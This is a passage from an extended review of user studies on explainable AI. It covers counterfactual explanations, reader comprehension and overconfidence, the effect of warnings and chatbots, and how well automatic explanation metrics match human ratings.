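*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) tested whether readers notice what an explanation leaves out. The study recruited 200 people in the UK through Prolific, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Each person saw four types of explanation for predictions of disease risk. About half saw explanations of a logistic regression, a model that adds up weighted features, and the rest saw explanations of a decision tree. The researchers chose these simple models so that every explanation would be accurate and any misunderstanding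 could not come from an explanation that misdescribed the model.

In one of the counterfactuals, a person with a high predicted risk would have had a low one with a glucose level of 150 and a body mass index (BMI) of 30. Participants then judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer from the explanation. The first concerned stated information, for example that lowering only the BMI to 30 would have been enough (false). The second concerned unstated information, that BMI and glucose were the most influential of the seven features for this person. The correct answer to the second was "cannot infer", because the counterfactual doesn't show how influential each feature was.

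The table shows how often people answered each kind of question correctly. In their text, Xuan and colleagues give the exact accuracy on unstated information only for counterfactuals. The other three figures are estimates calculated from their regression coefficients.

| Explanation | What it leaves unstated | Correct on stated information | Correct on unstated information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map of how two features change one person's prediction | Whether those two features matter most | 85% | about 24% |
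| Chart of each feature's overall importance | Whether raising a feature raises the risk | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | Whether the changed features matter most | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself, as an equation or a tree | The combined effect of features, or which matters most | 50% | about 27% |

Each question had three possible answers, so random guessing would get a third right. On questions about unstated information, people did worse than that for three of the explanations and only slightly better for counterfactuals. People who got all four questions about stated information right were not significantly better at the four about unstated information.

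Xuan and colleagues conclude that the easier an explanation is to understand, the more it misleads. The map and the importance chart, which participants rated the easiest to understand, fit this pattern. But four types of explanation are few to base a rule on, and the model itself doesn't fit, since it was hard to understand and still left most people wrong about what it didn't show. Much of the pattern depends on counterfactuals, and people may have answered "cannot infer" more often for these out of confusion. Participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than the map or the chart, and the least detailed of the four.

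Some questions were also debatable. One statement about the counterfactual that counted as true was that a glucose of 160 with a BMI of 35 would not have changed the result. A reader can be sure of this only by assuming that changing them to 150 and 30 is the smallest change that works. The researchers generated the counterfactuals with FACE, which is designed to find realistic and achievable changes, not necessarily the smallest ones. A careful reader could therefore defend the answer "cannot infer", which counted as wrong. Prior knowledge may also have influenced the answers, because many people already believe that weight and blood sugar matter most for diabetes.

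### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called the overconfidence that Byrne describes the "illusion of explanatory depth." It collapses once people have to explain how a device works, and *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) gives bicycles and zippers as examples. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, describes an experiment that found the same illusion with AI explanations. People consistently rated their understanding lower once they had to apply it.

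Xuan and colleagues connect their results to this illusion. For the importance chart and the model itself, people who wrongly drew a conclusion from unstated information were more confident than those who recognized that they couldn't draw one. For counterfactuals and the map, the difference was not significant. On average, though, participants were less confident about unstated information (67 out of 100) than about stated information (72), so they had some sense that their answers about it were less reliable. Participants also rated their confidence only once per answer, so the study couldn't show the drop that Rozenblit and Keil found.

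These mistakes are hard to fix because readers who wrongly think they understand an explanation have no reason to ask questions or look for a second one.

### Whether a warning is enough

One reply is that providers only need to add a note about what readers should not conclude. Tešić and Hahn tested such a note in their second experiment. About half of the participants read a note headed "Important note". For the counterfactual group, it explained that AI systems learn correlations, that a feature linked to higher pay may not cause it, and that the explanations describe only those correlations. The note had a page to itself, and participants saw a reminder of it before they answered the questions.

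The note helped. Among people who had read counterfactuals, those with the note recommended the changes less strongly than those without it (p = .01), and about as strongly as people who had seen only the prediction. But according to the 2022 preprint of the paper, people who had read both the counterfactuals and the note still recommended the changes more strongly than people who had never heard of the AI system (p < .001 against the control group without a note, p = .002 against the one with it). The note removed the effect of the counterfactuals, but not the effect of learning that an AI system uses these features. It made no significant difference to people who had seen only the prediction (p = .39).

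The researchers tested the warning under favorable conditions. It named the exact mistake they were measuring and appeared just before the question, so some people may have given the answer it seemed to suggest. The researchers did not check whether people still remembered the warning a week later.

Warnings about scope are harder to write, because an explanation leaves out far more than it includes. Xuan and colleagues doubted that a provider could list every omission, or that readers could apply such a list. They suggested adding a second explanation to supply what the first lacks, such as importance scores next to a counterfactual.

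Three of the five researchers have since tested both ideas in *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026). They first interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no training in machine learning. Each saw a counterfactual for Alex, an applicant who had asked for a higher credit limit. All nine understood that Alex would have to make the suggested changes together. Seven also assumed, without any basis, that the features in the counterfactual were the ones that had mattered most.

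Adding the missing information did not reliably correct such assumptions. One participant still assumed the changed features were the important ones after reading an explanation that gave the actual importance scores. Others picked a favorite explanation and used the rest to confirm what they already thought. The researchers argue that people also need to hear why their original conclusion doesn't follow.

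They then built a chatbot that does both and tested it online with 316 people. Half studied importance scores for one person's prediction, and the other half studied curves showing how the prediction changes as one feature varies. Each half had three groups. The first got only the explanation and a brief description of what it shows. The second could question a chatbot that pointed out when an explanation couldn't answer their question. The third had a chatbot that also brought up an explanation that could. Everyone then answered questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. The table shows how often they recognized that an explanation could not answer a question.

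| Support during practice | Importance scores | One-feature curves |
|---|---|---|
| Brief description only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that explained the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that explained the limits and gave a second explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

People who used a chatbot also got better at the questions that the explanation could answer, so they were not just answering "cannot tell" to everything. For importance scores, accuracy on these questions rose from 67.6% to about 80%. Explaining the limits therefore works, and works better when combined with the missing information. But people with the full chatbot still got more than a third of the questions that had no answer wrong.

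The result may also overstate what a chatbot could do elsewhere. The researchers had given it a list of the misreadings from their interviews, and the test covered mostly the same ones. Participants had to ask at least ten questions, which typically took six or seven minutes, and a real applicant might not do that. The online study also left out counterfactuals, so the evidence about them comes from nine interviews.

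A letter of refusal can't answer questions, so the limits have to be in the text. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, describe a 32-year-old applicant with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her a loan and suggests raising the balance to $14,000. She plans to earn $55,000 and save $5,000 a year, which would get her there at 34. Her plan assumes that the advice will still hold when she is two years older and earning more. It also assumes that saving more than $14,000 can't hurt. A complex model can break both assumptions. She may even assume that the same change would work for people like her, which in mathematical terms means that

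$$f(x) < t \le f\big(x + (x_C - x_0)\big) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ near } x_0.$$

Here $x_0$ is her application, $x_C$ is the suggested application, $f$ is the model's score and $t$ is the score needed for approval. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual gives no reliable information about the model's behavior if this condition fails and the suggested application has no safe range around it.

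They propose that the provider, who can query the model, calculate the limits and print them on a card. In their example, from a decision tree trained on German credit data, an applicant without savings learns that saving 100 Deutsche marks would have been enough. The card adds that more savings would also do, that housing makes no difference, and that a change of job might undo the result. This is more useful than a general warning because the applicant can check a plan against it. But the researchers left testing the card with readers to future work, and the card covers only the model, so it would not have stopped anyone from recommending the office plant.

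The card could even create a new misreading. An applicant who reads that the advice holds only if they do not open a checking account might well conclude that having one makes people worse at repaying loans, when the condition only reflects how the tree sorted past borrowers.

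## Whether a reader's taste for effortful thinking matters: a loan study

Explanation cards and chatbots help only readers who are willing to work through them. Psychologists measure this willingness with questionnaires about Need for Cognition, which is how much someone seeks out and enjoys effortful thinking. People rate how well statements such as "Thinking is not my idea of fun" describe them. The score measures disposition rather than ability, so someone who loves puzzles may still be bad at them.

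If people who enjoy thinking need different explanations from people who don't, a lender might benefit from writing more than one version. In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) looked for such differences in an experiment on loan decisions. The experiment also compared counterfactuals with three other kinds of explanation.

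### Eight loans and six kinds of help

The 288 participants came from Prolific, and few knew anything about lending. They read loan applications with eleven features and decided whether to accept each one. After eight practice applications with feedback, they judged eight more without it, earning an extra £0.12 for each correct answer. An answer was correct if it matched the one recorded in the data, so the score measured how well people judged loans, not how well they understood the AI.

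One group had no AI. Another saw a random forest's prediction, its confidence and its accuracy on test cases (83%). The other four groups each also got one type of explanation: three similar past applications, a chart of feature scores, an if-then rule, or three counterfactuals from DiCE. Cau and Spano chose the loans so that the AI would be wrong on three of the eight, to see whether people would follow its wrong predictions.

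They did. The table averages the researchers' figures for the individual loans.

| AI's prediction | Number of loans | People who followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Right, high confidence | 2 | 88% |
| Right, low confidence | 3 | 57% |
| Wrong, high confidence | 2 | 79% |
| Wrong, low confidence | 1 | 72% |

People who had an AI's help judged about 52% of the loans correctly. Guessing at random would have got 50% right, and always following the AI would have got 62.5%. The AI's stated confidence influenced people more clearly than any explanation did. When that confidence was high, people followed the AI more and found the decisions easier (both p < .01).

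### Harder to understand, and perhaps more useful

Cau and Spano expected feature scores to help most. Because they tested several hypotheses, they required p-values below .01 instead of the usual .05. Neither feature scores (p = .035) nor counterfactuals (p = .015) had an effect on accuracy that met that standard, and no two of the six groups differed significantly in direct comparisons. Taken at face value, the estimate for counterfactuals means they would raise a person's chance of a correct decision from 50% to about 60%.

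People rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than feature scores (p = .015), but not detectably harder than rules or similar applications. Those shown counterfactuals also rated the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy as harder to understand than people shown no explanation did (p = .039), although this information was the same for both groups.

In their abstract, Cau and Spano write that counterfactuals improved overall accuracy. The evidence is a follow-up analysis that separated the loans the AI got right from those it got wrong. In that analysis, counterfactuals had a positive effect on accuracy (0.87 in log-odds, p = .0015), but the effect was smaller by 0.84 when the AI was right (p = .013). In a model of this kind, the 0.87 normally describes only the loans the AI got wrong. If so, counterfactuals helped people reject bad advice and made almost no difference when the advice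 was good. Cau and Spano instead suggest that counterfactuals help in general but may confuse people when the AI is right. The analysis was unplanned and covers only about 48 people per group, so a new experiment would have to settle which interpretation is correct.

### No difference between the two kinds of reader

The researchers split participants into groups of 143 and 145 at the median Need for Cognition score, 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 5. They expected high scorers with explanations to decide more accurately and with less effort than low scorers, but found no significant difference in accuracy (p = .78) or effort (p = .47). Using the exact scores instead of two groups did not change this. The estimated gap in accuracy was under one percentage point, with a margin of error of about five points either way, so a large difference is unlikely in this task.

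Both groups also ranked the applicant's details as most important to their decisions, followed by the explanation, and then the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy. Cau and Spano had expected low scorers to rank the AI's information above the explanation.

Even if high scorers do better overall, a lender benefits from tailoring explanations only if different ones work best for high and low scorers. With about 24 high scorers and 24 low scorers for each kind of help, this experiment could have detected such a difference only if it was very large.

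Earlier findings on the trait are mixed. In a study of music recommendations that Cau and Spano describe, explanations made low scorers more confident in their playlists and high scorers less confident, but a follow-up by the same team found no such effect. In a nutrition experiment, high scorers did better when the system made people think before relying on its advice. Experiments on mazes and job applications found no difference. Cau and Spano note that the trait has mostly mattered when people had to do something themselves, such as opening the explanation or deciding before seeing the AI's advice. People had to open the explanations in the music study, but the follow-up always displayed them.

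If that pattern is real, the trait may affect whether people read an explanation more than whether they understand it. Someone refused a loan has a stronger reason to read than a volunteer earning £0.12 per answer, so the trait could matter even less in practice. Gender is no better a guide to wording explanations. Women relied on the AI more often than men in Röber and colleagues' study of interval counterfactuals, but that does not show what either group understood.

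### Sorting readers by what they already know

Tailoring explanations to readers' knowledge may be better than tailoring them to personality. Suffian, Khan and Bogliolo (2022), in *Towards Human Cognition Level-based Experiment Design for Counterfactual Explanations (XAI)*, proposed building explanations around the three lowest levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to order learning goals by difficulty. Those levels are knowing the facts, comprehending them and applying them. In the loan example, an applicant at the lowest level knows that the lender looks at income and debt. One who comprehends the decision can explain why a debt of 10 would have been enough at an income of 40. One who can apply the rule can also work out what would happen at an income of 45.

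In their design, a novice and an expert see the same counterfactual, and each says whether it is satisfactory. If both are satisfied, the system keeps it as an explanation for everyone. If only the expert is satisfied, the system treats it as specialist material and offers the novice a lesson on the terms and the reasoning. If only the novice is satisfied, the system flags the model as possibly wrong. If neither is satisfied, the system sends the explanation back for repair.

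The third of these outcomes is a good safeguard, because a novice has no way to tell that a prediction is mistaken. But the design relies on people saying they are satisfied, and a reader who wrongly infers a fixed debt limit would probably be satisfied. The proposal includes no user data, so it gives no evidence that sorting readers this way improves understanding.

### Teaching an explanation in parts

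Bo, Hao and Lim (2024), in *Incremental XAI*, adapted explanations to human memory instead of to individual readers. Everyone first learns a simple rule for typical cases and then the changes that apply to unusual ones. They compare this to physics teaching, where students learn Newton's laws before relativity.

Their example is an AI that predicts house prices from the number of bathrooms, living area, quality grade and age. A program splits the houses at a living area of 2,500 square feet. For the smaller houses, which are the majority, the explanation gives a price for each unit of each feature, such as \$95,000 per thousand square feet. For the larger houses, it adds an increment of \$120,000, making \$215,000. To find these numbers, the program minimises

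$$\sum_k \left(\tilde{y}_k - \hat{y}_k\right)^2 + \lambda \sum_r |\Delta w_r|$$

where $\hat{y}_k$ is the AI's price for house $k$, $\tilde{y}_k$ is the price the explanation gives, and $\Delta w_r$ is the increment for feature $r$. The second term penalises every increment, so the program drops those that add little and the reader has less to remember. A larger $\lambda$ makes the explanation shorter and less exact.

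The researchers compared this format with three others. The last column shows how far each explanation's price was from the AI's on average.

| Format | What the reader has to remember | Gap from the AI's price |
|---|---|---|
| One rule for all houses | One set of numbers | \$68,400 |
| Base rule plus increments | One set and a few changes | \$53,800 |
| Separate rules for small and large houses | Two sets | \$48,500 |
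| A new rule for every house | A new set each time | \$32,400 |

In the main experiment, each of 160 people learned one format over 30 houses. For each house, they estimated the AI's price first without the explanation and then with it, and then saw the answer. Without the explanation, people who had learned the single rule missed by \$270,100 on average, and the other groups missed by \$172,600, which is still 29% of the average house price. On the larger houses, both formats that divide houses into two types beat the format with a new rule for each house.

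People who had learned the base rule plus increments, or the single rule, took about 47 seconds per estimate, compared with 56 for the others. But they predicted the AI's prices no better than people who had learned two separate rules, and did not remember the numbers significantly better. The formats got similar ratings for helpfulness. Bo and colleagues therefore have good evidence that increments made the two rules quicker to use, but only weak evidence that they made the rules easier to remember.

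The pass rate on the screening test matters more for lay readers. Before the experiment, people had to show that they could read the explanation and do the calculations, and 160 of 496 passed. The results therefore describe the third of volunteers who could already use a small table of multiplications.

### Language models as rewriters

Large language models, programs that generate text, could spare readers the calculations by putting an explanation into words. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) gave 128 people seven explanation charts, once alone and once with a text written by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The charts showed, for example, which features had raised a patient's predicted risk. Each text described the AI's task, how to read the chart and what the chart showed in that case.

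Agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01 (both p < .001). People who rarely used explanation tools gained most. Nobody had to predict anything, so the gain could be real understanding or the illusion of it. People spent only about 5% longer on pages with the text (p = .092), surprisingly little for six extra paragraphs. Some texts also included reasons for trust unrelated to understanding. One, about a system that inspects circuit boards, mentioned that such charts had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%.

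Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to judge whether someone earned above a threshold or whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw a language model's prediction, and three of the four groups also read its reasons in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive prose. The explanations did not significantly change accuracy (p = .44). People who read the neutral explanations followed the model more often than those who saw only the prediction (p = .03), both when it was right and when it was wrong.

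Marusich and colleagues also describe an earlier system, XAIStories, which turned feature scores and counterfactuals into short narratives. General readers found the narratives more convincing than the originals in 93% of cases for feature scores and 90% for counterfactuals. The feature-score narratives also greatly improved people's objective understanding of the model. This is the best evidence here that rewriting explanations can improve understanding, but it does not cover counterfactuals.

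Other studies found that language models often fail to write for a particular kind of reader. In *ELI-Why* (2025), GPT-4 answered "why" questions for readers at three levels of education, and people recognised the intended level only about half the time. Readers in *Mind the Prompt* (2026) matched explanations of a construction plan to the intended reader 49.8% of the time, which beat chance, but only 36.7% of the time when the text was for non-experts. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025), people rated an assistant that adjusted to their expertise as more helpful than a standard one (3.08 against 2.84) but harder to understand (3.46 against 3.61). Non-experts thought the standard assistant suited their level better, possibly because the adjusted answers were long and still contained jargon.

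*ReLay* (2026) found that people understood plain-language summaries better when a language model tailored them to each reader's questions than when an expert wrote one version for everyone. The benefit did not vary systematically with age, health or familiarity with the topic, so readers may have gained from asking questions, and the personal details may have added little.

### One good version or many

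*Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) tested a program that learned which explanation format suited each of 60 people, weighing their preferences against their performance. Compared with randomly chosen formats, people preferred the program's choices (p = .04) and followed bad advice less often (p = .03). But the program did no better than giving everyone explanations in words, which an earlier stage of the research had identified as the best format. Personalisation could still be useful where nobody has tested which format is best, or for people who can't use the usual one.

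Surveys of preferences point in a similar direction. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) calls for explanations that fit the individual, because preferences varied with demographics, mental load and context. But people generally preferred complete explanations to selective ones, which supports having a good default.

The case for tailoring explanations is stronger when readers differ in obvious ways. Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, based their design principles for adaptive explanations partly on interviews with six nursing staff in German home care, whose language backgrounds and qualifications varied. They have not yet shown that such explanations improve comprehension, but a nurse needs an explanation in a language she reads well. In *ContextualSHAP* (2025), some participants also valued explanations in their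 native language. Lay readers gained most from text about the specific case, while experts could read the charts without it.

No comparable evidence supports tailoring explanations to Need for Cognition. A lender would have to give applicants a personality questionnaire and would still have no evidence about which version to send to whom. The applicant's goal, such as getting the loan or contesting the refusal, is a better guide, and the lender can ask about it directly.

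A common compromise is a short explanation with more detail on request. If the pattern in the music and nutrition experiments is real, people who enjoy thinking will open the extra pages and others will miss what is in them. Similarly, in *Show Me How*, people who had used chatbots before got more out of the conversational agent than novices did. The short version should therefore include anything an applicant could lose money by missing, such as the fact that the debt limit depends on income.

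## Whether automatic scores agree with people's ratings

A lender that wants one good default explanation has to choose it from the several a program can generate. Automatic metrics are the cheapest way to choose because they don't require recruiting readers, but they only help if people also prefer the explanations that score well. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Felix Liedeker and three other researchers at Bielefeld University in Germany computed seven metrics for each of 85 counterfactuals and compared them with 167 people's ratings of the same counterfactuals.

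### Seven scores for one explanation

Three of the metrics are the ones that most programs try to keep low:

$$\text{Sparsity}(x, x') = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \mathbf{1}(x_i \ne x'_i)$$

$$\text{Proximity}(x, x') = \sum_{i=1}^{d} |x_i - x'_i|$$

$$\text{Closeness}(x') = \frac{1}{5} \sum_{i=1}^{5} \lVert x' - x_{(i)} \rVert_1$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, and $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 for each feature that changed and 0 for each that did not. The cases $x_{(1)}$ to $x_{(5)}$ are the five training cases nearest to the altered case, and the double bars with a 1 mean the same sum of absolute differences as in the formula for proximity. Closeness therefore measures plausibility in the computed sense.

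For the refused applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 15, cutting the debt to 10 changes one feature by 5, so it has a sparsity of 1 and a proximity of 5. Moving to an income of 43 and a debt of 12 changes two features by 3 each, so it has a sparsity of 2 and a proximity of 6. Closeness depends on the lender's records. If the five past applicants most like the altered case differ from it by 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4, its closeness is the average of those differences, 2.4.

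The other four metrics are less familiar. Diversity is high when the changed features are only weakly related in the data, so changing income and postcode would usually score higher than changing income and rent. The oracle score multiplies the model's probability for the desired output by that of a second model trained on the same task, so 0.9 and 0.6 give 0.54. The trust score divides the altered case's distance from the nearest cases of any other class by its distance from the nearest cases of its new class. A score below 1 for a loan would mean that the altered application is approved but is closer to refused applications than to approved ones. Completeness takes the five features that mattered most to the model's original decision and measures what share of their combined importance belongs to features the explanation changes.

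These scores overlap. The researchers turned each categorical feature into columns of 0s and 1s, so changing a feature's category alters two columns. Every feature in their mushroom data set is categorical. If they measured distance over those columns, a mushroom's proximity is twice its sparsity.

### Little agreement, and not in the same direction

The three data sets concerned whether a mushroom is edible or poisonous, which of seven weight categories a person falls into, and whether a patient has heart disease. One program generated all the counterfactuals. It pulls each altered case towards a typical example of the desired class, and it found a valid counterfactual for 991 of 2,108 test cases. The researchers picked 85 counterfactuals that covered the range of metric scores, including all 25 for heart disease.

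Each participant saw 12 explanations as tables with the changes highlighted. For each one, they judged whether the model's prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. About 24 people rated each explanation. Answers to the five questions tended to be correlated, so the researchers also averaged them into a combined score, although the accuracy question is about the model, not the explanation.

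| Data set | Explanations | Metrics related to ratings | Correlations (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 30 | Sparsity, proximity, closeness, diversity | −0.38 to −0.64 |
| Obesity | 30 | Diversity, trust score, completeness | 0.37 to 0.52 |
| Heart disease | 25 | None | Weak, with mixed signs |
| All three together | 85 | Trust score | 0.307 (p = .004) |

A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square gives the share of variation that two quantities have in common. Across all 85 explanations, the trust score therefore accounted for about 9% of the variation in the combined score. The other six metrics had correlations with the combined score between −0.1 and 0.1.

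Some stronger relationships cancel out in the pooled figures. Diversity, for example, correlated negatively with ratings for mushrooms and positively for obesity. The strongest correlation for mushrooms (−0.64) is too large to be due to chance, even among the 126 that the researchers calculated for the separate data sets. But a developer who used the mushroom ratings to decide which scores to aim for would have moved diversity in the wrong direction for obesity.

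The heart disease result is weaker evidence than it seems, because with 25 to 30 explanations per data set, a correlation had to be about 0.5 or more for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The study would have missed a true correlation of 0.3 about two times in three. The researchers accept this, arguing that a metric good enough to replace people's ratings would show a large effect. That argument is fair for replacing ratings, but a metric with a correlation of 0.4 could still be useful for weeding out poor explanations before a user study.

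Average ratings also differed little between explanations, which left the metrics little to predict. The combined score averaged 2.10 on a four-point scale, with a standard deviation of 0.22 across explanations. Some of that spread comes from chance differences in who rated which explanation. If individual scores for the same explanation typically vary by about 0.7, chance alone would make the average of 24 people's scores vary by about 0.14. People agreed poorly with one another, and the researchers report that even the averages were only modestly reliable. All 85 explanations were also valid and came from a program that aims for small, realistic changes. Sparsity and closeness might matter a great deal to readers when explanations are terrible, but hardly at all once a program has removed those.

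### Which end of the scale is good

The Bielefeld researchers also conclude from the directions of the correlations that people prefer fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms and more comprehensive explanations for obesity. This is correct only if a higher number means a better rating. But the answers ran from 1 for "Definitely Yes" to 4 for "Definitely No", and the researchers don't mention reversing them.

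The published averages suggest that the scale was not reversed. Understandability has the lowest average of the five questions, at 1.87. On the original scale, this means most people found the explanations understandable. On a reversed scale, it would mean that most people did not, and that understandability was the explanations' worst quality.

An earlier survey by three of the same researchers makes the reversed reading very unlikely. In *An Empirical Investigation of Users' Assessment of XAI Explanations* (2024), Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues asked 280 people the same five questions, on the same scale, about explanations of credit decisions. They reported percentages, so the direction of the answers is clear. Most people called the explanations understandable, and far fewer thought them detailed enough.

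So unless the researchers reversed the numbers just before calculating the correlations, their interpretation is backwards. Without that reversal, people would have given better ratings to mushroom explanations that changed more features, and worse ratings to obesity explanations that covered more of what mattered to the model. Even a higher trust score would have gone with worse ratings.

Common sense doesn't settle whether the researchers reversed the scale. In the 2024 survey, explanations with more features seemed more detailed to people. The mushroom result fits that pattern only if the researchers did not reverse the scale, and the obesity result seems to fit it only if they did. The safest course is to ignore the stated preferences and keep only the strength of the correlations and the fact that their direction differed between data sets, since neither depends on the scale.

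### Simple and complex counterfactuals

The 2024 survey also has results on the length and structure of explanations. It compared three types of explanation with one to three features each. Plain ones gave the main reasons for a prediction ("because X"). Counterfactuals described what would have changed the prediction. Complex counterfactuals, which the researchers wrote by hand, also included a change that would have made no difference ("even if X"). Each person rated eight explanations of one type.

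| Features mentioned | Understandable | Detailed enough |
|---|---|---|
| One | Under 75% | About 35% |
| Two | Over 80% | About 50% |
| Three | Over 80%, slightly below two | About 60% |

Liedeker and colleagues describe a "sweet spot" of medium complexity. This summarises the totals reasonably well, but the totals combine types of explanation that behaved differently. Plain explanations became more understandable with every added feature, complex counterfactuals became less understandable, and the number of features made little difference to ordinary counterfactuals. The totals for one feature also contain no complex counterfactuals, since an "even if" sentence needs at least two features. The survey therefore does not support the idea that a counterfactual with one change is easier to understand than one with three, which is the usual reason for minimising sparsity. It suggests that one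 change may give people too little information.

About 75% of people found ordinary counterfactuals understandable, compared with about 70% for the other two types. Just over half thought complex counterfactuals were detailed enough, compared with about 40% for the others.

These percentages measure how people felt about the sentences, as the survey did not check what they had understood. Each complex counterfactual combined an "even if" change to one feature with a "but" change to another, and gave the same prediction as before. It's hard to see what a reader should conclude about the second feature from that, yet about 70% called such explanations understandable. Participants also reported a lot of experience with machine learning, averaging 2.92 on a scale from 1 (none) to 4 (extensive). The average in the 2026 study was 2.67. If these answers are accurate, many of the raters were not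 strictly lay users.

### Combining the scores

Developers usually report several metrics together, assuming that this gives a fuller picture. The Bielefeld researchers tested this assumption in their 2026 study by trying to predict people's ratings from every combination of one or more of the seven metrics, 127 in all. For each combination, they trained five types of model to predict each of the five ratings and the combined score in each data set.

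They used cross-validation, which means training the model on four fifths of the explanations and testing it on the rest, then repeating this until every explanation has had a turn in the test. They measured success with

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_k (y_k - \hat{y}_k)^2}{\sum_k (y_k - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $y_k$ is the average rating of explanation $k$, $\hat{y}_k$ is the model's prediction and $\bar{y}$ is the average of all the ratings. A perfect model scores 1, and one that gives every explanation the average rating scores 0. A negative value means that the model did worse than that, so a developer would be better off ignoring the metrics and guessing the average every time.

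Suppose three explanations have ratings of 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2, and a model predicts 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9. Its squared errors add up to 0.18. Guessing the mean rating, 2.0, for all three gives 0.08. The model's $R^2$ is therefore 1 − 0.18/0.08 = −1.25, almost exactly the average for linear regression in the study.

| Type of model | Average R² |
|---|---|
| Random forest | −0.474 |
| Nearest neighbours | −0.887 |
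| Linear regression | −1.253 |
| XGBoost (a sequence of decision trees) | −1.874 |

The fifth type, generalised additive models, often failed to produce a result at all.

The researchers present one case in detail, predicting how satisfying people found the heart disease explanations. Random forests had a positive $R^2$ for 95 of the 127 combinations of metrics. The best reached 0.331 with three metrics, and the average was 0.067. The researchers call this case representative, but random forests did much better in it than they did overall. The 0.331 is also the best of 127 attempts on 25 explanations, so it is probably partly luck, and a developer who used those three metrics on new explanations should expect a lower $R^2$.

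Predictions got worse once the models used more than about three or four metrics, which the researchers take as a sign that the metrics do not complement each other. The small samples are a simpler explanation. Each model learned from only 20 to 24 explanations, and with so few examples, extra inputs tend to make predictions worse even when they contain useful information. The researchers calculated that they would have needed about 42 explanations per data set to reliably detect an $R^2$ of 0.30 and about 89 to detect 0.15. The test shows that these scores could not predict these ratings, but it would take a much larger study to find out whether the scores contain anything of value to people.

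In *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations in Financial Text Classification*, Dobiczek, Altmeyer and Liem (2025) found a similar mismatch for text. A model had classified sentences from the US Federal Reserve's monetary policy committee as favouring tighter policy, looser policy or neither. Three programs rewrote 100 sentences to change the classification, and native English speakers rated the fluency of the results from 1 (poor) to 5 (good).

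Developers often estimate fluency with perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. Perplexity barely correlated with people's ratings (r = −0.06), and the program with the worst perplexity produced the sentences that people found most fluent. Only the two measures of how much the text had changed correlated with fluency (both r = −0.21), perhaps because a lightly edited sentence keeps more of its original human wording. Central bank employees also judged plausibility, and none of the six metrics correlated significantly with their answers. However, they rated versions of only five sentences, so only the strongest relationships could have been detected.

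### Thirty scenarios and eight qualities

If automatic metrics leave out what people care about, the next step is to ask people about more qualities. In *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Domnich, Välja and colleagues (2024) collected a set of ratings called CounterEval, mainly to train language models to imitate them. They started from real outputs of counterfactual programs, on topics such as income and diabetes, and edited some to get a wide mix of good and bad explanations. Some involved changing a person's age or lowering their level of education. Others required a pay rise of €1,000 or €10,000, or changed two connected features, such as study hours and grades, in conflicting directions.

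They recruited 206 people on Prolific and dropped 10 who had failed at least three of their quality checks. Each remaining person rated all 30 scenarios, which took 42 minutes on average. Besides overall satisfaction, they rated seven qualities:

| Quality | What people judged | Average (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | The suggested actions are practical and realistic | 3.27 |
| Trust | The changes would bring about the desired outcome | 3.16 |
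| Consistency | The parts of the explanation do not contradict each other | 3.69 |
| Completeness | The explanation is enough to explain the outcome | 3.38 |
| Understandability | They understood the phrasing well | 4.82 |
| Fairness | The explanation is unbiased and avoids sensitive features | 3.89 |
| Complexity | The level of detail is right | −0.26 (from −2, too simple, to 2, too complex) |

Satisfaction averaged 3.02 and ranged from 1.4 to 5.21 across scenarios, a far wider spread relative to the scale than among the Bielefeld explanations.

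In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich and four colleagues used these data to find which qualities go with satisfaction. Feasibility and trust had the strongest association. When someone rated one explanation a point higher than another for feasibility and the same for everything else, their satisfaction was about 0.36 points higher on average. The difference was also 0.36 for trust, and 0.17 for completeness. Together the seven ratings accounted for about 76% of the variation in satisfaction. Without feasibility and trust, the other five still accounted for 58%, and completeness became the strongest predictor.

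These models also worked on scenarios that were not in their training data ($R^2$ of 0.72 for linear regression), whereas the values in the Bielefeld study were negative. But the tasks were very different, because Domnich and her colleagues predicted one of a person's answers from the same person's other answers about the same scenario. Someone who dislikes an explanation will tend to mark it down on everything, and the researchers found that most of the qualities reflected a single general impression. Some people may have called a suggestion feasible because they liked it. The 76% therefore partly measures how consistent each person's answers were.

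The analysis also can't show that understandability is unimportant, although it had a slightly negative weight (−0.07) once the other ratings were included. The researchers deliberately worded every scenario clearly, and no scenario's average understandability rating was below 3.92, so the ratings varied too little to explain much of the variation in anything else. In addition, the question was about phrasing, so a person could understand every word of "with a debt of 10, you would have been approved", get the rule wrong, and still honestly give it a 6.

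### Feasible to a program and feasible to a person

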